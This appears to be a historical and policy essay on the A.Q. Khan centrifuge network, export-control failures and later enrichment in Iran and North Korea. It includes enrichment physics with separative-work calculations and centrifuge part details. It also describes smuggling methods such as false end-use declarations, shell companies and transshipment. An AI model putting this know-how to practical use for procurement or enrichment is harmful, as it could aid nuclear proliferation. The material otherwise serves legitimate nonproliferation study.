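# The Break-up of the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Network and the Proliferation Security Initiative, and Their Lessons for Dangerous AI

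## Uranium centrifuges and the export controls meant to contain them

In October 2003 the United States and its allies stopped the German-owned cargo ship BBC China on its way to Libya and seized parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for power stations and bombs. The seizure, and Libya's disclosures two months later, exposed a network led by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan that had been selling this technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya since the late 1980s. The case now comes up in debates on artificial intelligence (AI) because some proposals for containing AI, among them *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), take nuclear treaties as their precedent. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison as misleading.

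### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent is the lighter uranium-235, the only one of the two that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. It is hard because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them depends on their small difference in weight.

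A plant first turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound of one uranium atom and six fluorine atoms that is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas when warmed. Natural fluorine has only one isotope, so any difference in weight between two molecules comes from the uranium. Molecules containing uranium-235 weigh 349 atomic mass units and those containing uranium-238 weigh 352, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

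The gas then enters the rotor, a thin-walled tube that spins inside a vacuum casing. The spin presses the heavier molecules harder against the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. In a simple rotor, the ratio of light to heavy molecules is higher at the axis than at the wall by a factor of exp(ΔM·v²/2RT), where ΔM is the difference in mass per mole (0.003 kilograms), v the speed of the wall, R the gas constant and T the temperature. At a wall speed of 350 metres a second, roughly the limit for an aluminium tube, the factor is about 1.08. At 500 metres a second, which requires very strong steel, it is about 1.16. Gas near the axis also drifts one way along the tube while gas near the wall drifts the other. This circulation multiplies the small gain until the two ends of the rotor hold noticeably different mixtures, which small scoops draw off separately.

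A single machine still enriches only a small amount of gas, and only slightly, so engineers pipe many machines together into a cascade. The machines in each group run side by side to handle more gas, and each group passes its enriched gas up to the next group and its depleted gas back down. The depleted gas that leaves the bottom of the cascade is called tails.

The unit of effort for all this is the separative work unit, or SWU. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium with a uranium-235 share of x_f, and turns it into P kilograms of product at x_p and W kilograms of tails at x_w. The work is then

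SWU = P·V(x_p) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f), with V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x)).

The function V is zero for an even mixture of the isotopes and grows as the mixture gets purer in either direction. By the formula, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, with tails of 0.3 per cent, takes about 193 SWU and 218 kilograms of natural uranium. Producing 25 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb by the usual international standard, takes about 4,800 SWU.

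By the same formula, and with the same tails, a plant that has enriched uranium to 4 per cent, the level used in ordinary reactor fuel, has already done about two thirds of the work of reaching 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. The plant must remove some 825 of the 993 heavier atoms to reach 4 per cent, and only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent. This matters a good deal for arms control because a centrifuge plant built for fuel uses the same machines as a bomb plant and is most of the way to being one.

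Khan's network sold two Pakistani centrifuge models, the P-1 with an aluminium rotor and the P-2 with a rotor of maraging steel, a nickel alloy that heat treatment makes exceptionally strong. According to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, 500 P-1s could make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium in a year, while the 10,000 P-2s that Libya later ordered would have made enough for roughly ten bombs. At those rates, one bomb a year would take about 2,000 P-1s or 1,000 P-2s.

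### Which parts are hard to make

A centrifuge has about a hundred different parts, and a few of them account for most of the difficulty of building one. The rotor must be light, straight and almost perfectly balanced, because it spins at tens of thousands of turns a minute and a small flaw will tear it apart. Tradefin, a South African engineering company that worked for the network, built the complex equipment that feeds gas into a cascade and removes it, but failed to make P-2 rotors. The bearings are also difficult to make. At the bottom, the rotor stands on a pin in a lubricated cup with fine grooves, and at the top, ring magnets steady it without touching it. The centrifuge's motor needs an inverter, which converts mains electricity to a much higher frequency.

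Much of the rest is ordinary machined metal. The Malaysian company SCOPE made stationary aluminium components, which accounted for about 15 per cent by number of all the components destined for Libya. Its representatives later said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Exporters and customs officers could hardly be expected to recognise such parts on sight.

Drawings alone are of limited use to a buyer, because much of the skill is tacit, learned by doing the work or from someone who has done it. Iran paid about $3 million for a set of designs in 1987. It struggled to build centrifuges from them and came back in 1993 for actual machines and parts, according to Corera's *The nuclear shopping-mall*.

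### The controls before 2003

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five of its members as nuclear-weapon states. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. The other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in return keep access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

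The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Traditionally they counted the nuclear material and visited the plants that a government had declared, which was a poor way to find undeclared plants. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the agency drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider rights and required states to report exports of specifically nuclear equipment, but each state could choose whether to accept it. Albright and Hinderstein also point out that smugglers lie about what their goods are for, so the exporting government does not know that it has a nuclear export to report.

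The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control the trade itself after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 1979 it had 15 members, including the Soviet Union. Norman Lamont, then a junior energy minister, told the British parliament that before a member exported anything on the group's list, it asked the buyer's government to promise peaceful use, international safeguards, physical protection and limits on passing the goods on (Hansard, 1979). In 1992 the group added a separate list of dual-use goods, which have both ordinary and weapons uses. The group's guidelines were voluntary. Members told one another which exports they had refused but not which they had approved, and they did not routinely tell the IAEA about refusals.

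In practice, the controls depended on national officials. A company that wanted to sell a listed item applied to its own government for a licence, usually with an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the goods and for what. Officials could check the certificate only if they knew something about the buyer or if the destination country's government was willing to investigate.

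### Where the controls failed

An item that was not on a list needed no licence. Lamont told the House that a British company broke no law by exporting general-purpose goods of this kind. The lists were slow to include inverters. Pakistan began asking a Dutch company for them in August 1975, but Britain did not require a licence for the relevant types, with an output between 600 and 2,000 hertz, until 9 November 1978. Early the next year it added inverter components and equipment for making centrifuge parts. Khan's plant at Kahuta had been enriching uranium since April 1978.

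A Dutch case over maraging steel turned out worse. Slijper (2007), in *Project Butter Factory*, a study of Khan's Dutch suppliers, reports that the company VDT shipped 6,200 tubes of this steel to Pakistan between November 1976 and September 1979, when customs officers at Schiphol airport held another 300. (*The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague, gives 6,500, the sum of the two figures.) VDT's managers believed that the tubes would go into centrifuges. The court still acquitted the company in 1984, because nobody could prove that the tubes had been developed specifically for that purpose. The law considered what a product was designed for, regardless of how the buyer meant to use it.

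In 1985 Henk Slebos, a Dutch trader and old friend of Khan's, tried to export 10,000 hard steel balls, 4 millimetres across, the size used in the Dutch enrichment plant's centrifuges. His permit application described them as bicycle balls. The Dutch economics ministry proposed adding steel balls 2 to 6 millimetres across to its control list, but the next revision of the rules left them out, and Slijper could not discover why. The general remedy is a catch-all clause, which lets officials refuse any export they suspect is for a weapons programme, even if the item is not listed. Several countries, including the United States, already had one, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not agree until May 2004 that every member should.

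The locations of the workshops and shipping routes weakened the controls further. Malaysia had capable workshops but was outside the group, and its officials had little reason to ask what an aluminium part was for. South Africa and Turkey were members but enforced their own laws badly. Their membership may even have helped the smugglers, because other members shipped goods to them with almost no checks on the final use. The parts went from the workshops to Dubai, where officials in the free-trade zone examined little of what passed through. Traders there repacked the parts and sent them on, a practice known as transshipment. Most of what inspectors later found in Libya had gone through Dubai, some of it more than once.

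One government's refusal to allow an export also achieved little if the buyer could get the goods from another country. The Dutch authorities blocked Slebos from supplying a Japanese lathe to the Punjab Fertilizer Company, which they believed was a front for Pakistan's nuclear purchases. His lawyers replied that the company had since bought two identical machines directly from Japan.

These failures stemmed from an assumption that the danger came from governments. The NPT binds states, and the suppliers' guidelines were promises between states. A private broker who lived in one country, ordered parts in a second and shipped them through a third could avoid breaking the laws of all three, or risk only a light penalty. The UN Security Council did not oblige all states to make such trade a crime until it passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004. At a time when others were praising the network's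 break-up as a success, Albright called the whole affair a massive failure of export control, according to the Wilson Center's event summary, *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*.

### Khan in the Netherlands and Pakistan's buying network

Khan was born in Bhopal in 1936, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and went to Europe in 1961 to study. In May 1972, with a new doctorate in metallurgy from Leuven, he joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up under the Treaty of Almelo (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013). The treaty's rules allowed citizens of other countries to see secret information only if all three governments agreed, but nobody asked them about Khan. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that within a week of starting he was inside the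 enrichment plant at Almelo, without clearance but with his employers' consent.

Corera does not think Khan arrived as a spy. Khan took it hard when Pakistan lost the 1971 war with India, and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, he wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto to offer his services. Late that year his employers asked him to translate documents on two German centrifuges, the G-1 and the more advanced G-2, and he had the documents to himself for 16 days. His questions eventually worried the Dutch authorities, who had him moved to other work in October 1975 but, at American urging, did not arrest him. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and details of nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

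The Dutch state's 1980 report said that investigators could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it on, according to a passage reproduced by the archive Kernenergie in Nederland. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel says the public version left out the 4-M, a highly secret centrifuge discussed in the classified version. The machines themselves are better evidence. A British inspector who had once worked at Urenco saw Iran's centrifuges after 2003 and recognised them, down to the tolerances of the parts, as models from the early 1970s. Laufer traces the P-1 to the German G-1, while Slijper traces it mainly to Dutch designs, but both derive the P-2 from the G-2.

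The list of companies may have been as useful as the drawings. Pakistan had little industry and had to buy what it could not make, a point the Labour MP Tam Dalyell pressed on Lamont in 1979. Pakistan had begun buying before Khan left. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached the Dutch company about inverters. Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory in July 1976, and Pakistan placed orders with firms Khan knew. His former employer, FDO, received orders for vacuum and measuring equipment worth 1.3 million guilders (about €600,000) in 1979.

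That spring, after the press had picked up the story, the Dutch government largely closed the open route, and Pakistan relied more on middlemen. Slebos, who had studied metallurgy with Khan at Delft, was one of the most useful. In 1981 the electronics company Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders to OPAK, a Swiss letterbox company that an adviser had set up for Slebos. OPAK sold the goods on to a cover firm in Islamabad and made a profit of 450,000 guilders that year. The adviser then created a shell company in London to serve as the stated destination. Khan's laboratory also used its own tricks. Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*, drawing on Mark Hibbs's reporting, describes how it buried a forbidden component in a large order of unneeded goods. The controls made procurement slower and more expensive, and they made it profitable for people like Slebos. When a Dutch court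 convicted him over an American oscilloscope, he ended up with a suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders.

By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, and Khan was reportedly ordering twice as many components as its programme needed. He could sell the surplus, along with P-1 centrifuge parts that the newer P-2 had made redundant. Christopher Clary's thesis, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, concluded that the export business grew directly out of part of this buying operation.

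### Timeline, 1975 to 2004

- **1975:** Pakistan starts buying centrifuge components in Europe (August). Khan leaves the Netherlands (December).
- **1976:** Khan founds his enrichment laboratory (July).
- **1978:** Pakistan enriches uranium for the first time (April).
- **1983:** A Dutch court convicts Khan of espionage in his absence. The conviction falls on appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons.
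- **1987:** The network makes its first known deal with Iran.
- **1997:** Deliveries to Libya begin, and probably transfers to North Korea.
- **1998:** Pakistan tests nuclear weapons (May).
- **2001:** Pakistan's government forces Khan out of his laboratory (March).
- **2003:** The United States launches the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary arrangement for stopping weapons-related shipments (May). The BBC China is stopped (October). Libya renounces its nuclear weapons programme (December).
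- **2004:** Khan confesses on Pakistani television (4 February).

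## What the Khan network sold and how it was organised

In 1987, Iran became the first country known to buy from Khan's surplus, at a time when its relations with Pakistan were unusually good. Libya and North Korea became customers in the 1990s. Much of the inside detail comes from Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. He met Khan in the 1980s while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory, and later arranged much of the network's shipping. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published Tahir's account. Tahir had reason to understate his role, and he got some dates wrong.

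### Iran

The network's 1987 offer to Iran included centrifuge designs, sample machines and items for making weapon components. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that Iran told the IAEA it had accepted the designs and machines but declined the items for weapon components.

The second deal came in 1994 or 1995. Khan asked Tahir to send Iran two containers of used, surplus P-1 centrifuges from Pakistan, and Tahir forwarded them from Dubai on an Iranian company's merchant ship. An Iranian brought the payment, about $3 million in UAE dirhams, in two briefcases, which ended up in the Dubai apartment where Khan stayed on his visits. (Corera gives the same sum for the 1987 designs, but that was a separate payment.) By 1996 Iran also had drawings of the P-2 centrifuge. It told the IAEA that it did nothing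 with them until 2002, which the inspectors found hard to believe. Iran said its officials met the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999.

Other governments turned Khan down. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary told Iraqi intelligence that Khan would supply a bomb design, help with enrichment and use a company he owned in Dubai to buy whatever else Iraq needed from Western Europe. Iraq's weapons scientists suspected a trap and advised asking for a sample. UN inspectors later found the correspondence on a farm belonging to Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, and the scientists told them that no sample came. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer.

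### North Korea

Investigators know least about the network's dealings with North Korea. Khan travelled there, and North Koreans visited his laboratory until at least 2001. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary by the researcher Daniel Salisbury, reports that North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges and measuring equipment around 2000.

The 24 centrifuges were useful as patterns to copy, but there were too few of them to produce a bomb's worth of uranium in a reasonable time. Even if all 24 had been P-2s, each doing about 5 SWU a year, they would have needed about 40 years to do the 4,800 SWU required.

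### Libya

Libya was the largest customer and took the longest to persuade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a review of the whole Libyan programme, describes a meeting in January 1984 at which Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official. The official thought the project was beyond Libya's means and declined. New talks between 1989 and 1991 led to an agreement, and some drawings and components arrived in January 1991. The Libyans felt they had overpaid. The UN imposed an embargo in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told inspectors they had seen this equipment and received some of it.

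Libya at first did not disclose these contacts and said its dealings with Khan began in 1995. It corrected the record in 2007 and 2008, after members of the network had given the IAEA a different account. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, the correction put the first contact about a decade earlier. Tahir remembered Libya approaching Khan in 1997.

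The first real deliveries began that year, with 20 assembled P-1s and components for 200 more. Two P-2s followed in September 2000, but one lacked the surface coating that keeps uranium hexafluoride from corroding the metal, so it could not enrich uranium. Libya nonetheless ordered 5,000 P-2s and then doubled the order to 10,000, together with the pipes, vacuum equipment and electrical drives for a complete plant. To fill the order, the network had to find or make about a million centrifuge parts.

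Albright and Hinderstein put the capacity of such a plant at roughly 50,000 SWU a year, or 5 for each machine. They allow 200 SWU for a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, which gives 250 kilograms a year, or ten bombs at 25 kilograms each. The second figure is easy to check, because the formula in the previous section gives 193 SWU per kilogram. As for the machine, the physicist Paul Dirac showed in the 1940s that no centrifuge can do more separative work than

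δU = ρD · (πL/2) · (ΔM·v²/2RT)²

where L is the length of the rotor and ρD, the density of the gas times its diffusion coefficient, is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ kilograms per metre per second for uranium hexafluoride. The last bracket is the exponent from the separation factor in the previous section. For a rotor one metre long with a wall speed of 500 metres a second, roughly a P-2, the limit comes to about 17 SWU a year. Real machines fall well short of it because the gas inside them never circulates ideally, so 5 is a fair figure for a P-2 that runs properly.

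Making ten bombs a year would also have required far more uranium hexafluoride than Libya had. The plant would have used about 55 tonnes of natural uranium annually. In 2000 and 2001 the network delivered some 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, containing about 1.35 tonnes of uranium. If that was natural uranium, it would have supplied the full plant for about nine days and yielded a quarter of the enriched uranium needed for one bomb. Libya had discussed buying 20 tonnes of hexafluoride, enough for two or three bombs. It also had 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, roughly thirty years' supply, but no way of converting it into hexafluoride. Albright and Hinderstein say the network had promised to provide that ability, but the IAEA found no sign that it did.

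The origin of the 2 tonnes is still disputed. Tahir said Khan told him it was flown from Pakistan, while RUSI names North Korea as the source. IAEA scientists compared impurities in the material with those in historical samples and found no match, though they established the route the cylinders had taken.

Components for the P-2 centrifuges started to arrive in large numbers in December 2002. A year later Libya had many casings and other stationary parts but no rotors, so it could not complete any machines from this order. It also had most of the equipment for a workshop, code-named Machine Shop 1001, where it was supposed to make centrifuge parts itself.

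In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya the design of a nuclear weapon. Libyan officials later handed the papers to inspectors in two white plastic bags, reportedly from a Pakistani clothing shop. Albright and Hinderstein describe drawings of 95 to 97 per cent of the parts of an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the uranium from all sides. The design appeared to be for a Chinese warhead from 1966. At about 500 kilograms and nearly a metre across, the warhead was too large for Libya's missiles but would have fitted Iranian and North Korean ones. Libya said it had done nothing with the papers, and the IAEA judged that Libya lacked the ability to make the components. The inspectors worried more about copies, since much of the network's material was in electronic form. Members of the network also had documents on casting and machining highly enriched uranium that were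 more recent than a related one found in Iran.

How much Libya paid for all this is uncertain. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, wrote in his memoirs that the agency believed the price was $100 million. When his officers mentioned this figure to the Libyans, the Libyans said they had thought it was $200 million. Salisbury takes the story as a sign of dishonesty among those involved, and middlemen may have pocketed the difference. The two sides may also have been counting different things, for example the goods delivered and the whole order. Libya later gave the IAEA details of its payments, but the inspectors' 2008 report does not include a total.

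### Who did what, and who knew

For the Libyan order the network could no longer rely on Pakistan's surplus, so it contracted the work out. The IAEA counted 13 countries, from Liechtenstein to South Korea, in which companies or individuals had made or shipped something. The main participants, according to Tahir and to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, were these:

| Place | People and companies | Work for Libya |
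|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan and his laboratory | Designs, used P-1s, sample P-2s |
| Dubai | Tahir and several trading companies | Orders, payments, repacking and shipping |
| Malaysia | SCOPE | Stationary aluminium parts |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs | Valves and other parts, machine tools, supervision at SCOPE |
| Switzerland and South Africa | Gotthard Lerch, Gerhard Wisser, Daniel Geiges, Johan Meyer's company Tradefin | System for feeding gas to the centrifuges and removing it |
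| Turkey | Gunas Jireh, Selim Alguadis | Aluminium castings and a dynamo (Jireh), electrical cabinets and voltage regulators (Alguadis) |
| France and Dubai | Peter Griffin, a British engineer | Plans, a lathe and a furnace for Machine Shop 1001 |

Tahir is the only source for some of these roles. He said Griffin also arranged for Libyan technicians to train in Spain, but Griffin denied any dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment.

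The Malaysian police believed that some of the suppliers, mostly Europeans who had worked with Khan since the 1980s, knew what the parts were for. They thought others did not, including SCOPE, a company with about 30 permanent staff. SCOPE machined 14 types of component from aluminium that could be bought without a licence, for about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time). It sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

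Urs Tinner, who supervised the work, also worked for the CIA, as did his family. He took back each drawing when a part was finished, saying that he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the files from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took his hard disk and his personnel file. The staff had suspected nothing. Malaysian police had an interest in clearing a Malaysian company, but specialists at the country's nuclear licensing board also could not tell from photographs what machine the parts belonged to.

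In South Africa, the people involved knew more. At a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, Tahir asked Wisser, a German engineer who had worked for South Africa's own nuclear programme, to find a company that could build some pipework. Tahir said it was for a refinery in the Emirates. Wisser told the police that he "couldn't quite believe it", but the job carried a $1 million commission, and he brought in Meyer, whom he knew from the nuclear programme. Tahir refused to meet Meyer and passed messages to him through Wisser. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Wisser lent Meyer his colleague Geiges to correct them.

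Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he had known he was building part of a nuclear plant, but his lawyer said nobody had told him which country it was for. Two men who called themselves Egyptians spent a week testing the system in May 2003. Meyer gave them a list of questions, including who the customer was, and never got an answer. Wisser and Geiges maintained that they had thought the system was for purifying water, which a South African magistrate found hard to believe given Wisser's career. The network stayed secret partly because it told each participant very little about the others, and partly because it paid participants well for their lack of curiosity.

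The finished system filled 11 shipping containers. The Los Angeles Times reported that it could have served 1,000 centrifuges and made enough uranium for several bombs a year. That is too high, because 1,000 P-2s at 5 SWU a machine would have made enough for about one bomb a year. Tradefin was also supposed to make the rotors for these machines, and a lathe for the job arrived from Dubai in late 2000. Meyer's lawyer said that Tradefin gave up on the rotors because it could not get the special steel in South Africa. The lathe went back to Dubai a year after it arrived, and American investigators eventually found it in Libya.

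### A loose network, a star or a supply chain

Tahir told the police that this was a loose network with no rigid hierarchy and no head or deputy head. This account served his interests, since others had been calling him the deputy. The European traders did work loosely, each with his own company and contacts, and several had known Khan since his years in the Netherlands. But they depended on Khan for the designs, the sample machines and the introductions to customers, none of which they could have replaced.

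*Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005) treats countries as the members of the network and finds that they formed a star, with Pakistan at the centre and the buyers at the points. Montgomery argued that the buyers still needed help from someone with practical experience, which very few countries could provide. He was responding to people who thought decentralised networks had made the spread of nuclear weapons almost impossible to stop without harsh export controls or overthrowing governments. He recommended putting pressure on the central country instead, with rewards as well as threats. This works only if that country's government can control its own scientists, which was doubtful in Pakistan.

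Justin Hastings, a political scientist in Sydney, argued in 2012 that the shape of a smuggling route depends on whether its organisers can use a state's resources. When Pakistan was buying for its own programme, its agents had embassies, diplomatic bags and government aircraft, and could send goods home more or less directly. The Libyan project depended on commercial shipping and on places with relaxed officials, so nearly everything passed through Dubai, where outsiders could watch it or stop it. Stephanie Lieggi, in *Technology, not Geography, Drives Current Nuclear Trafficking Decision Making*, replied that smugglers choose routes mainly to suit the goods. Brokers who were still buying for Pakistan's government after Khan's fall also used Dubai and commercial carriers, and diplomatic bags are no use for large machines. She also doubted that anyone would repeat the Pakistani cases.

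The Libyan deliveries offer some support to both Hastings and Lieggi. According to Tahir, uranium hexafluoride and some complete centrifuges went by air directly from Pakistan to Libya in about 2001, within two years of the sea shipments through Dubai. The network evidently still had some access to Pakistani aircraft and used it for small, sensitive cargo, while a million newly made parts had to go as ordinary freight. Hastings and Lieggi hardly differ on policy, as both want more help and attention for the countries these goods pass through.

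Neither approach explains whether a buyer can use what arrives. Hastings, Stulberg and Baxter (2025), in *Technology, Materials, and Knowledge Transfer in Nuclear Proliferation Networks*, therefore study two networks, one that moves goods and one that moves know-how, and compare North Korea, Iran and Pakistan on both. In an earlier conference paper, *Success and failure in nuclear proliferation network strategies*, Hastings still relied on economics and geography to explain why North Korea had built a bomb and Iran had not, although both had smuggled in similar ways. Treating know-how separately seems an improvement, because Libya had plenty of parts but hardly anyone who could use them.

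Albright and Hinderstein saw the collection of centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals as the most important part of the network's business. If they are right, arresting the traders would not be enough, since anyone with a copy of the files could start again. But according to a 2010 account from the Carnegie Endowment, Albright has also said that a network as wide as Khan's is hard to organise and therefore rare.

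### Did Pakistan's government authorise the sales?

Pakistan's government denies that it authorised the transfers. In February 2004 Khan took sole responsibility, which many experts read as an attempt to spare the government embarrassment. At other times he claimed that he had been authorised to transfer centrifuges, or that his associates had done it without his active involvement. Neither Khan nor the government has produced proof. Pakistan allowed the IAEA to send Khan written questions but let no foreign investigator interview him.

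Albright takes a middle position, that people higher up supported or approved the centrifuge transfers to North Korea, but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran. The evidence that they backed the North Korean transfers is circumstantial. The two governments were openly cooperating on conventional weapons, which Pakistan gave as the reason for North Koreans' repeated visits to a guarded nuclear laboratory. It is hard to see how those visits could have continued without anyone in authority knowing. Iran, by contrast, paid in cash in a private apartment, and the Iraqi intelligence officers who recorded the 1990 offer believed that the motive was money.

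Tahir's account of flights from Pakistan to Libya suggests that the Pakistani state was involved, though Khan may have had enough standing to put crates on an aircraft without a minister's approval. Christopher Clary, in the thesis summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, concluded that the network had, for the first time, put everything needed for a nuclear weapon beyond any state's control. His conclusion seems right for the network's dealings with Libya but too strong for those with North Korea.

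### How far the network helped its buyers

Albright and Hinderstein believe that Iran and Libya would have been severely hindered without the network, which let Iran skip many difficult steps of research. They thought Libya could have been making significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the end of the decade if nobody had exposed the network.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues almost the opposite, that Khan's help slowed his customers down. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole, and his plans were incomplete and partly wrong. The centrifuge had a long rotor made of several tubes joined by flexible bellows. Such a rotor has to pass through speeds at which it vibrates violently, whereas a short rotor made of one tube stays below those speeds and is much easier to build. Montgomery cites an estimate by the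 physicist Scott Kemp that Pakistan needed six years to complete its eventual design, while countries that developed the simple kind on their own took an average of two. The buyers also lacked the original designers' tacit knowledge, such as why a part had to be a certain size. Khan himself said that the Iranians and Libyans did not have the infrastructure or the trained people.

Montgomery notes that the countries that ask for help tend to be the ones least able to use it, which is a difficulty for this argument. Their slow progress may be due more to their own weaknesses than to any failing in the help, and a comparison with countries that managed alone cannot separate the two.

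Libya comes closest to a test, because it had first tried to develop a centrifuge without Khan. A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they never got one to work. After the first delivery of Khan's machines, they took three years to test a single P-1 successfully, in October 2000. They then began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had completed none of them by April 2002, when they moved the equipment for security reasons. The network got Libya further than before, but not very far, and RUSI notes that much of the equipment barely left its packing crates. Albright and Hinderstein's forecast also depended on somebody producing 10,000 steel rotors. Nobody in the network had managed to deliver them, and the new Libyan workshop seems unlikely to have done better.

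How much the network appears to have helped Iran depends on when one looks. Montgomery wrote in 2005 that none of the three buyers had significantly shortened its development time. Iran had recognised that its first centrifuge was poor, but could not test a new design until 2009. By 2023, however, it had developed at least ten models and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium. It is impossible to say how much of this Iran owes to Khan, because it also ran its own large smuggling operation, much like the one Khan had built for Pakistan.

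Montgomery also cites the network's exposure in support of his argument. All three buyers used related machines, so investigators who understood one programme could recognise purchases for the others, and the same knowledge helped the makers of Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's centrifuges. This is true, but the advantage came from the work of intelligence services. If they had missed the network, Khan's sales would have looked much more like plain help to the buyers.

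North Korea is the hardest case for Montgomery. It chose the better P-2 centrifuge and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. When the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited its plant in 2010, he saw about 2,000 centrifuges that appeared to be running. Montgomery answers that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not make it happen sooner. He accepts that the centrifuges have since added to the size of the arsenal, which matters a good deal to North Korea's neighbours.

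### Iran and North Korea in 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. There may be another at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the attack began. Inspectors had planned to visit it the day the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

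The IAEA last estimated Iran's most highly enriched stock on 13 June 2025, at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that inspectors cannot establish how much of it remains or where it is. They have not been back to the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling.

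North Korea, where the IAEA has had no inspectors since 2009, is expanding its uranium enrichment. The agency used satellite images and the country's own press photographs to identify a second enrichment building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, with room for up to 28 cascades, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). An annex to the plant at Kangson, near the capital, appears to have started operating in January 2026. By late October, North Korea had also finished the outside of an extension to the original Yongbyon plant, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

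## How intelligence services got inside the network and why they waited

Western governments knew about Khan long before they stopped him. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep watching him. From the late 1990s, the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, worked their way into his business while it was supplying Libya. Few records are open, so the public account rests mostly on memoirs by and interviews with participants, who have reputations to protect, and on the case before a Swiss court that questioned three of the CIA's informants in 2012.

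### The arrests that did not happen

Laufer dates the two American requests to the late 1970s and early 1980s. But Ruud Lubbers, who was Dutch economics minister in 1975 and prime minister from 1982 to 1994, told a radio programme that the Dutch had held back in 1975 and again in 1986, according to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). Stop Wapenhandel traces Laufer's version to a New York Times report of December 2004. Lubbers is probably right about the first request at least, because he held office on both of his dates and Khan lived in the Netherlands only until December 1975.

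Lubbers said that in 1975 the Americans thought it would be enough to cut Khan off from Urenco. According to Rediff (2005), the Dutch security service, the BVD, also asked his ministry not to act. Ten years later the CIA was still following Khan without any obvious breakthrough. Lubbers raised the matter again, and the Americans again wanted Khan left alone. Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report* (2005) noted that the State Department would not discuss events so long past.

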